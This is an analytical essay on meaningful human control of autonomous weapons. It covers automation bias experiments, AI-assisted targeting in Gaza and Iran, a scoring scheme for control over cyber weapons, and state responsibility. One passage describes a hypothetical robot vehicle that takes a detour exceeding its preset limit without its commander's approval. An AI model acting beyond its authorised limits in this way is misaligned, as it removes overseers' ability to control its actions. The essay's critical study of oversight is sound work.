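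Suppose an operator has ten seconds to approve each person a program recommends for attack. The program takes no account of the family in the next room, and its designers built it for a different country. Even if the operator approves the attack, tracking fails because the family's presence ought to matter but has no effect on what happens, and tracing also fails if nobody understands how the program behaves in its new setting.

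Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, combines this theory with Ekelhof's by distinguishing two levels of control. At the operational level, planners and commanders decide the objectives, location and acceptable risk before a launch. At the design level, engineers build a weapon that responds to the planners' and commanders' reasons and that someone can understand. Planners need to understand how a weapon behaves to choose it sensibly, and designers need to know how the force will use it to build in the right limits. Umbrello therefore wants the experts who plan operations to sit on design teams.

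Umbrello also concludes that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic when both levels work, since a weapon, like a soldier, then acts within a larger plan. This goes too far, because a plan can keep a weapon within an area without preventing it from hitting the wrong target there. Umbrello partly concedes this for ground weapons in fast-changing situations, where planning may not be enough and the weapon's design would have to compensate.

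### Thermostats and grenades

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to every morally relevant feature of their surroundings. Wood replies that people control many things that respond to no reasons at all. Suppose someone sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a colleague visits who becomes ill in the cold. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's needs, but its owner still controls it. Wood then imagines a thermostat that adjusts to how warm its owner feels. On the day of the visit, the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the heat. The owner has forgotten a duty to the colleague but, in Wood's view, has not lost control. Similarly, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses that control criminally.

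Wood extends this to weapons that nobody can reach after launch. For Wood, the "policy loop", a term taken from Sean Welsh, in which people set the rules that the weapon follows, matters more than the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. If the users understand the weapon's weaknesses and choose its area, hours, sensors and target types accordingly, the weapon extends their will. Wood compares it to a grenade. A soldier who throws one into a building cannot know exactly who is inside or where the fragments will go, but nobody says that the soldier has no control over it.

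The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Wood separates having control from using it well, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a failure to respond to good reasons as a failure of control. Wood's usage is closer to ordinary speech, but it makes knowing that a weapon was under control little help in judging whether an attack was careful.

Wood insists on competence. A combatant who knows that an anti-tank weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and sends it out at night to lower that risk, keeps control even if the weapon hits a bulldozer. By Wood's test, the ill-informed officer with the database-wiping software was not in control.

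### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the word "control". They take meaningful human control to mean direct oversight with a chance to intervene, and they object that it depends on communications and slows operations. They start instead from mission command, which goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army and is now NATO's command philosophy. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine take the subordinate's place while the human commander keeps ultimate authority. They place accountability more in the whole unit and its controls than in one supervisor's power to intervene.

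Devitt used the term slightly earlier, in 2023, for a narrower arrangement in which people specify well-bounded actions in advance for a range of scenarios, much as patients leave instructions for their doctors.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends its report, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of disciplined initiative one would want from a human subordinate.

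It is probably acceptable for an automated ambulance to relax its limits when nobody can check on it, but the same behaviour in a weapon would be alarming. Mission command among humans also depends on mutual trust, and on subordinates who can refuse an order and answer for what they do. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust anyone, so they require only that the commander have justified confidence in it. When the subordinate is a machine, someone else has to take on the responsibility that a human subordinate would have carried, and calling the relationship "command" does not settle who.

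Heather Roff thinks much of this dispute rests on a misreading of "meaningful human control". In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), Roff writes that the term meant the processes, rules and institutions by which humans manage force before, during and after a war. It never meant physical control over a weapon, which nobody has had even over a sling stone or an arrow once it is in the air. For Roff, the difficult question is about authority, namely which tasks a commander may delegate and on what terms.

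Roff is right that institutions were always part of the idea, but in their 2016 paper she and Moyes treated them as a support for human control over each attack, not a substitute for it. Wood's argument needs the stronger claim that institutions alone can be enough, at least for weapons beyond anyone's reach.

### A weapon with a target type, an area and a time limit

Loitering weapons, such as the Harpy, are a good test case for system control. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts many of them as autonomous under the broad definition. It is less certain whether armed forces let them attack without supervision. Heller (2023) considers this unclear for the Lancet, which Russia uses in Ukraine, because a human normally supervises its missions.

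*Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) describes attacks in which the planners do not set the specific time and place at which force is applied. Both depend on what the sensors detect and on stored target profiles, in what *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) calls the "sensor-analysis-force process".

In a hypothetical mission, a force sends the kind of anti-tank weapon that Wood discusses to attack tanks in a rural area of four kilometres by five, between two and four in the morning. The weapon has no link back to a human. Its radar, microphones and vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car, but not reliably from a bulldozer.

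| When | Who | What they control | What they cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before | Designers and testers | Which readings count as a tank, and how close the match must be | Where anyone will use the weapon |
| Weeks before | Intelligence staff and lawyers | Whether enemy tanks use the area and are lawful targets | Which tanks will come |
| The day before | Planners | The target type, the area and the hours, which they set at night because farmers and builders are then at home | Who will be out that night |
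| Shortly before launch | Commander | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | What will change after launch |
| 2.00 | Launch crew | Whether to load the limits correctly and launch | What will change after launch |
| 2.00 to 4.00 | Nobody | Nothing, because the weapon attacks whatever matches | |

At half past two, a stray shell blocks the road to a village, and two council workers bring a bulldozer to clear it for an ambulance. The weapon detects the bulldozer as a large, loud, heavy object and attacks it.

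The planners chose the night because they had thought about bulldozers. They could allow for the chance of meeting one, but no decision before the launch could account for this particular bulldozer, because the workers had no reason to be there until the shell landed. Other late changes are easier to plan for. A commander who knows that a ceasefire is possible can choose a weapon with a recall signal. If a tank crew might surrender beside a running engine, the weapon needs a sensor that can show the surrender and a person to check the image.

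The people in the table controlled the risk of hitting civilians but not what happened at half past two. Wood would accept this description but add that it fits every weapon, since circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight. This argument works well for bullets and grenades but less well for a two-hour search, and Wood agrees that precautions must increase with the gap in time and distance.

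Limits set in advance also satisfy only the law's planning requirements, not the duty to cancel an attack on a target that turns out not to be military. To meet that duty, the force needs someone watching who can stop the weapon, or a time limit so short that little is likely to change. A ten-minute limit would have spared the council workers, though the weapon might also have missed the tanks.

### The problem of many hands

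The most obvious objection to placing control in an organisation is what philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the bulldozer case, the designers put a warning in the manual, the planners relied on the manual, the commander relied on the planners, and the crew followed orders. If asked who is responsible, each can truthfully say that their own part was small or that somebody else had the missing information.

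Supporters of the system view sometimes overlook the drawbacks of spreading control across many people. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants, and argues that people are wrong to ask only about the operator when designers and campaign planners could also have exercised control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides the work among developers, commanders and operators and adds that "No single actor bears all responsibility." This description is fair, but the families of the six noncombatants would be right to worry that it might also be used as an excuse.

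Hepworth and colleagues reply that a hierarchy of control and a chain of decisions always lead up to the use of a weapon, so a chain of responsibility always exists. Responsibility is easier to trace in armed forces than in looser organisations. In NATO's targeting cycle, for example, one identifiable commander approves each target on the list. But people in the chain can make decisions without understanding them.

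The tracing condition is more useful because it requires at least one person to understand both the system and its possible effects. If the engineers know how the target description fails and the planners know what is in the area, but nobody knows both, the condition should count as unmet. However, it is weakened by accepting a person who was merely "in a position to understand", so a commander who had not read the test report might still count. For a weapon that nobody can recall, it would be safer to require that the person who authorises the attack actually has the knowledge.

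*Choking engine of war* (Danielsson and Ljungkvist, 2022) finds that scholars of targeting have questioned the traditional picture of a human agent but have not worked out what kinds of agency people have within the targeting process. Until someone does, "the system" is an incomplete answer to the question of who was in control.

### Whether any bureaucracy would qualify

Every professional armed force has planners, lawyers and committees, so almost any of them could claim system control on the basis of its organisation chart. Ekelhof's own material shows why that isn't enough. US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that staff who lose sight of the objectives can fall into "blind target servicing". NATO may also start a campaign with few prepared targets, because member states find it politically awkward to study countries they are not in conflict with. The force could then run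 out of targets within days or weeks and spend its time reacting to events. It might no longer do the careful work of the second phase, even though all six phases would still exist.

Wood assumes that states act in good faith and try to obey the law. This assumption is sensible when asking whether control over an autonomous weapon is possible, but it does not help determine whether a particular state has that control.

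Roff answers that the institutions set rules, and that forces may not use a weapon that fails to meet them. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* goes further and asks states to specify where, when and by whom judgement is exercised, which at least gives outsiders something to check. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, analysed recent battlefield experience and concluded that a narrow focus on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons. It recommended a "safety net" of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. This is a strong reason to add safeguards early in the process, but it does not show that a force can safely remove the last safeguard.

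### What the technology does to the people

All these replies assume that the people in the system still think as they did before the machines were introduced. The political theorist Elke Schwarz denies this in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), rejecting the idea that technology is a neutral tool. Schwarz argues that people who work with AI systems choose among the options on the screen, at the speed the software sets, and that their idea of a good decision changes to fit these conditions.

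Part of the case is psychological. People make routine decisions by quick, automatic reasoning and keep slower deliberation for difficult ones. Fast computer systems encourage quick reasoning, in which people play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. With automation bias, they also stop looking for evidence against the computer's answer. Users may also misunderstand how a system reaches its answers. One image classifier distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a user who saw only its answers could easily have thought it recognised wolves. Speed makes both problems worse. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand, with a person choosing from a list of "objects of interest".

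Schwarz draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people act as moral agents only if they see themselves as such, know enough to foresee the likely results and decide by a process that is their own. Wood's account and the tracking condition also build on Fischer and Ravizza's work. Both concern whether a machine can carry out a person's decision, while Schwarz asks whether the decision is still the person's.

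Schwarz's argument is mostly about operators, but it may be an even stronger objection to the idea of system control, which relies on people early in the process. Ekelhof reports that new autonomous technologies are arriving first in the intelligence branches, which do most of the targeting. If a program picks the buildings that analysts study, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander may each approve a judgement that none of them made. The force would appear to have three safeguards, but all three could fail for the same reason.

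Wood accepts much of this. Decision-support tools can become "will-offloading" systems, whose users defer to the machine and stop acting as agents. So someone who approves every strike on a program's advice may have less control than someone who carefully plans the launch of a weapon that nobody can call back. Wood attributes this partly to the order of events, because a recommendation that comes first influences everything the human thinks afterwards. A force could respond by having analysts record their own view before they see the program's. Ekelhof is more hopeful and thinks better information could increase human control, but warns of an unacceptable loss of control if forces introduce the technology carelessly.

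Much of the evidence on trust in computers comes from people who had to decide quickly. Schwarz's argument is therefore weaker for planners who have weeks to study a target. It becomes stronger as an army shortens its targeting cycle, which is a large part of what armies hope to achieve with AI.

### When system control is a checkable claim

A claim that "the system had control" is worth something only if evidence could show it to be false. Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) is a helpful starting point. It breaks control into elements that include awareness, the choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability. It also lists ways in which awareness fails, such as ignorance of the system, too much trust in it and poor knowledge of the surroundings. Together with the objections above, this suggests conditions that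 an investigator could check for a particular attack:

- The force can name who made each important decision, when, and with what information, from records that it made at the time.
- The person who authorised the attack knew how the weapon fails and what was likely to be in the area. An investigator can compare the test reports with the briefing.
- The weapon could not leave its area, outlast its time limit or relax its own matching rules, and trials had shown this.
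- Planners had listed the changes that would make the attack wrong. For each, either someone was watching and could stop the weapon, or the commander had accepted the risk for a stated period.
- People in the process sometimes refused. A board that has never rejected a target may have had excellent candidates, but an investigator should want to see cases in which staff overruled a program or a commander suspended a strike.
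- When an attack went wrong, the force found the decision that had contributed to it and changed something.

The bulldozer mission could meet most of these conditions. The fourth is the most doubtful because nobody was watching, so meeting it would depend on whether the commander had knowingly accepted two hours of risk to anyone out with heavy machinery. The database-wiping operation fails the second condition, however carefully the engineers had recorded their tests.

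## Testing whether human control is real

Records showing that an officer approved an attack cannot prove that the officer would have refused a bad target. If a person would have approved whatever the machine recommended, the approval was a formality, because removing that person would have changed nothing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) warns that time pressure and complexity can make oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful in practice".

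Researchers test whether human control is real by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Journalists have tried to find out how much time reviewers had in actual wars. One proposal would score human control over cyber weapons and set a pass mark.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. A fair test of control therefore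 has to count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by checking features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft. Each aircraft was partly hidden, and participants had seven or ten seconds to classify it. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the recommendation was right.

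People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, while those who got every round right did so 18 per cent of the time.

The pattern suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people more deferential, which would be a problem for a force that gives its analysts a one-day course. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign participants' backgrounds, so people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. Their main measure also counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. It therefore measures how much the adviser influenced people, and is only indirect evidence of whether they trusted it too much.

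In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers followed it (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), against 18.2 per cent of the comparison group's (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

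The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had finished its testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This gives some support to the idea that training can make human review real, but the cadets were volunteers who answered an email for a small amount of course credit, and the civilians they were compared with had taken the survey three years earlier. None of the cadets was tired, frightened or under orders to work at a fast pace.

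Algorithm aversion was almost identical in the two groups, at 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are hard to interpret because they probably include people who were already right and had no reason to switch. The number of rounds behind them is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 8.3 per cent has a similar problem, since some cadets who received wrong advice had presumably already made the same mistake. Among cadets who started with the right answer, the share who gave it up was probably higher.

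A third set of results looks much worse. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

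When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box changed people's minds 65.1 per cent of the time. When the robot endorsed their first answer, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the endorsement contained no information. A second endorsement of a military target may likewise raise confidence without adding information.

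The gap between 8 per cent and 58 per cent arises partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the machine contradicted the person. The tasks also differed, since the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the people in the drone simulation had to rely on a fading memory and never learned whether they had been right. Deferring to a second opinion is reasonable in that position, and Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their result may reflect uncertainty as much as the influence of AI. They also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

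Together, the experiments suggest that an observer should ask what a reviewer could see apart from the system's recommendation. Reviewers often resist bad advice when they have independent evidence and the skill to use it, but mostly follow it otherwise. A very accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users may be less likely to catch them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people miss an aid's errors more often when its accuracy is consistently high than when it varies.

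An interface can also narrow a choice before the person makes it. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a drone. They had six possible actions in an emergency, and in some conditions an AI aid greyed out several of them. Such a system's log would record a human decision without showing who had removed the alternatives.

### Review time in Gaza and Iran

The best-known claim about review time concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the two outlets they often spent about twenty seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts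 had to examine each target independently.

There is no serious dispute that the army used such software to help find targets, but the twenty-second reviews remain an allegation. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under the rules of engagement. They make the point in a footnote, and it doesn't settle the matter. But if they are right, the crucial human decision came earlier, when someone set the confidence level required for the program to put forward a name. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each name would still have been working from a list that depended on that decision.

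There is better evidence about the pace of strikes in the American war against Iran than about their review. The war began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and suggests targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, which credited AI with part of the first day's pace. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Maven gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

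The number of targets per day does not measure how long anyone spent on each one, because many teams work at once and staff may have prepared much of the list months before the war. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. If one person had spent a full hour on each target that day, the work would have kept about 42 people busy around the clock, which a large headquarters could easily provide.

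Staffing may be more revealing. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an American corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Some of the work that people no longer do was surely clerical, but unless all of it was, each target now gets less human attention.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a Washington hearing in September. These are informed opinions, but neither they nor the published tempo figures establish how many minutes a reviewer had for any particular strike.

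### The school at Minab

One strike from the first day shows why minutes alone would not settle the question. A missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, wrote in March that the US military had fired it and hit the school because of a "targeting error". Turse reported at least 175 deaths, while O'Connor later reported 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by late November.

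Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed American officials. Bloomberg published their account in September, and *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) and CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarise it. According to these officials, analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

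If this account is correct, a longer review might have changed nothing, because an officer who spent an hour with the same database would have found the same military site. The officer needed the 2019 note, or a recent photograph and a reason to look at it. The staff reportedly thought the software was checking the age of the data, and the company says this was never its job, so each could believe that somebody else had checked.

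Assuming that nothing is wrong because a machine has flagged nothing is an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors, because participants always gave their own answer first and could change it only after receiving advice. The cadets' good results are therefore little evidence that people would avoid the mistake that officials describe at Minab.

There is little evidence on whether Maven reduces harm overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of the technology in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for them can change at the same time. But the findings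 weaken confident claims that AI has already made targeting more careful. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. A force that does not investigate its strikes cannot know whether its reviewers are catching errors.

### A score for human control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) tries to express human control over autonomous cyber weapons as a number between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted sum of five parts, which draw on earlier accounts of meaningful human control, including tracking and tracing. The calculation for the Stuxnet worm is as follows.

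| Part | What earns full marks | Weight | Stuxnet's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Developers have documented how the system behaves in all the conditions of its use | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |
| Predict | The user can list the targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |
| Override | A designated operator can abort at any moment | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.0870 |
| Time | Hours pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0350 |
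| Audit | The system logs every action, and a body outside the unit can review the log | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.4395, or 0.44 |

Nayak and colleagues set a pass mark by imagining a reference system that only just satisfies two rules of international humanitarian law. They link the rule of distinction to Understand, Predict, Time and Audit, and require a score of π on each, where π is the highest probability that any one target in the set is civilian. Users must therefore understand and predict the weapon better when it is more likely to meet a civilian object.

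They link the rule of proportionality to Override and require a score of 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. If R is 15, the expected military advantage of an attack must be at least 15 times the expected civilian harm, and the required Override score is 14/15, or about 0.933.

The threshold is the reference system's total score. Override has the weight w_O, so the other four parts together have the weight 1 − w_O, and

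threshold = (1 − w_O)π + w_O(1 − 1/R).

With w_O = 0.30, π = 0.85 and R = 15, the threshold is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.933 = 0.595 + 0.280 = 0.875. For a wholly civilian target, π is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.98.

Nayak and colleagues scored eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states. The scores range from 0.19 to 0.66, so all eleven fall below the 0.875 threshold. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to American infrastructure networks for years, scored highest. A hypothetical defensive system with a legal review, full logs and a stop switch scores 0.91, which passes unless π exceeds 0.90.

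### Where the score breaks down

Nayak and colleagues chose the weights and R rather than measuring them, and call them illustrative. They show that the choice has a limited effect. With π at 0.85, varying R from 5 to 50 keeps the threshold between 0.835 and 0.889, and varying the weight of Override from 0.15 to 0.45 keeps it between 0.86 and 0.89. All eleven operations fail in every case.

The legal basis of the formula is weaker. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm but sets no ratio, and no common unit exists for comparing a disabled radar with a dead child. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted R = 15. Even if one did, it is unclear why that number should determine how good a stop button must be. A planner can judge the harm from a missile proportionate even if nobody can recall it, and a perfect stop button doesn't make excessive harm acceptable.

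The principle of distinction raises a similar problem. Attacking a hospital that has not lost its protection is unlawful however well the attacker controls the weapon, yet a system with perfect scores would pass the 0.98 threshold. Nayak and colleagues rightly caution that passing does not certify that a weapon is lawful, but this leaves it unclear what a pass means.

The test becomes too easy at the other end of the scale. If every target is certainly military, π is 0 and the threshold falls to 0.28. The reference system then scores zero on Understand, Predict, Time and Audit. Stuxnet, at 0.44, would pass whenever π was below about 0.23. The finding that every operation fails therefore depends on treating the targets as probably civilian. Nayak and colleagues calculate that it holds only when π is above 0.54.

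Planners who know too little about their targets can set themselves an easier test, as the database-wiping software in the invented case shows. One plausible scoring gives 0.5 for Understand, because the engineers specified what the software does but nobody studied how loosely it would match. Predict gets 0, because nobody could list the databases. Override gets 0.5 for a stop command that might not arrive, Time gets 0 because a deletion is over by the time anyone can see it, and Audit gets 0.5 for a log that only the unit reads. The total is 0.325. If the engineers believed before the release that there was at most a 5 per cent chance of any target being civilian, the threshold was 0.315, and the software passed. With the medicine supplier's database correctly included, the threshold would have been 0.98.

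A weighted total also lets strength in one part hide weakness in another. A system with full marks elsewhere and 0.60 for Override scores 0.70 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, and passes. Under the scoring guide, an abort command that depends on a channel that may be unavailable scores 0.5, so 0.60 is only slightly better. Nayak and colleagues found this example themselves and recommend also checking each part against its own minimum. That is the right remedy, but it makes the total redundant, since a system that meets all five minimums must also clear the threshold. Their proposed treaty clause nevertheless relies on the total.

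Nayak and colleagues give the lower score where public reporting does not cover one of the parts. This favours their finding that no documented operation passes, because lower scores make passing harder, but they claim the opposite. Intelligence services seldom publish their test reports or logs, so this probably affects many of the scores.

Suppose the makers of Stuxnet secretly understood it perfectly, could list every target and kept complete logs that outsiders could review. Stuxnet would then get full marks on those three parts, but with Override and Time unchanged it would score 0.722, still below the threshold of π = 0.875. Under the same assumptions, Volt Typhoon would rise to 0.853, just short of the threshold, and would pass if π were 0.80. The negative result is therefore fairly secure for Stuxnet and much less so for Volt Typhoon.

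The scoring guide also leaves room for disagreement, even though it gives 0 for Override where no abort path exists. Nayak and colleagues write that NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, had no built-in abort, yet they give it 0.29, the same as Stuxnet. They may have had another way to stop it in mind, but they do not say what.

As a check, they had three instances of a large language model score all twelve cases independently. The three agreed closely with one another, but their scores differed from the original ones by 0.20 on average, and their highest score for any real operation was 0.37, compared with 0.66 originally. They also failed the imaginary defensive system, scoring it 0.80 to 0.82. Nayak and colleagues report these results and acknowledge that it is uncertain whether any usable system would pass. Agreement among three copies of one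 model is weak evidence that human experts would agree, since the copies have the same training and probably the same blind spots.

### What an observer can measure

The five parts are still useful as separate questions. Together with the experiments and the reports from Iran, they suggest where measurement can help and where somebody has to make a judgement.

| Feature of control | What an observer can measure | What needs judgement |
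|---|---|---|
| Time to review | Minutes between opening a target file and approving it | Whether that was enough for this target |
| Independent information | Which sources the reviewer opened, how old they were and whether they shared an origin | Whether they were good enough to rely on |
| Resistance to bad advice | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the share of sound advice they reject | Whether the planted errors resemble real ones |
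| Ability to stop | How long a stop command takes and how often it fails in trials, including under jamming | How much risk of failure is acceptable |
| Predictability | How many of the targets hit in trials the planners had listed beforehand | Whether the trials resembled the place of use |
| Understanding | Whether the person can explain how the system fails | Whether the person grasped what that meant for this attack |
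| Lawfulness | Estimates of civilian harm, and later counts to compare them with | Whether the expected harm was excessive |

Planted errors deserve more attention than they get, because approval rates show very little about how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and two teams of reviewers each accept all the sound recommendations. A team that misses 8 per cent of the errors, roughly the cadets' rate, would approve 95 per cent of the list, including 4 wrong targets. A team that misses 58 per cent, the rate at which people in the drone laboratory gave way, would approve 98 per cent, including 29 wrong targets. An outsider could hardly tell the two teams apart from their approval rates.

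A force could run such a test in exercises by adding known mistakes to the queue. Some should be wrong recommendations, and others should be files with years-old data that the program does not flag, because officials describe that failure at Minab. The test should run at wartime tempo with the staff who would do the work, because results from rested volunteers may not apply in wartime.

Outsiders can do little of this testing by themselves because the armed force holds the logs, the test results and the list of sources each reviewer opened. For the Minab strike, the timestamps alone might show whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the target, but the Pentagon has not published them.

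## Automated operations by a state's own forces

The Minab strike was an act of the United States because the US military fired the missile, and the conduct of a state's armed forces is the state's conduct. This is true however carefully staff reviewed the target, and even if they didn't review it at all. Outsiders can't judge how careful the review was without the Pentagon's logs. The same rule applies when a military cyber unit releases software that finds its own targets, although lawyers disagree about why, and about whether some future machine might be too independent for the rule to apply.

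### The conduct of state organs

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function and however junior the person acting. Any person or body that is an organ under the state's own law qualifies, so armed forces and official intelligence agencies clearly do. Chen and colleagues give US Cyber Command, the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ as examples. They add that a team of officials and private security specialists might be an organ in fact, without formal status, if the state kept full authority over it.

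A claimant does not have to show that the government ordered the operation, controlled it or knew about it. Tests such as "effective control" are for private actors, whose conduct is not normally attributed to the state. Writers on military AI sometimes apply these tests too widely. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian journal, argues for the looser "overall control" test because AI makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation. This may be a good argument about a militia with AI weapons, but lawyers need no control test when a state's own army uses them.

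Intention seldom matters either. In his chapter on attribution in the book by Liivoja and Väljataga, Samuli Haataja explains that lawyers once required some degree of fault by the state's organs. The International Law Commission instead made whether fault is required depend on the rule that the state may have broken. A state breaches the ban on genocide only if it acts with intent, for example, but it can violate another state's sovereignty without meaning to.

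### Acts beyond authority

Article 7 extends the rule to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. Chen and colleagues imagine a military cyber officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another country's power grid without permission. The attack is still an act of the officer's state. Without this rule, a government could avoid responsibility for its forces' actions by prohibiting them in writing beforehand.

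The France-Mexico Mixed Claims Commission's *Jean-Baptiste Caire Case* (1929) shows that this holds even when officers act for private gain. Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. They later took him to their barracks, stripped him and eventually killed him somewhere else. Mexico was responsible even though the officers may well have been breaking orders because, as Haataja summarises the case, they wore uniform and used army barracks, and so appeared to act for the state.

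In *Thomas H. Youmans (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926), the Mexico/U.S.A. General Claims Commission allowed a claim over Mexican soldiers who, under an officer's command, opened fire on American citizens instead of protecting them from a mob. If a state is responsible for soldiers who shoot the people they should protect, it would be odd to excuse it when an officer's software wipes the wrong database.

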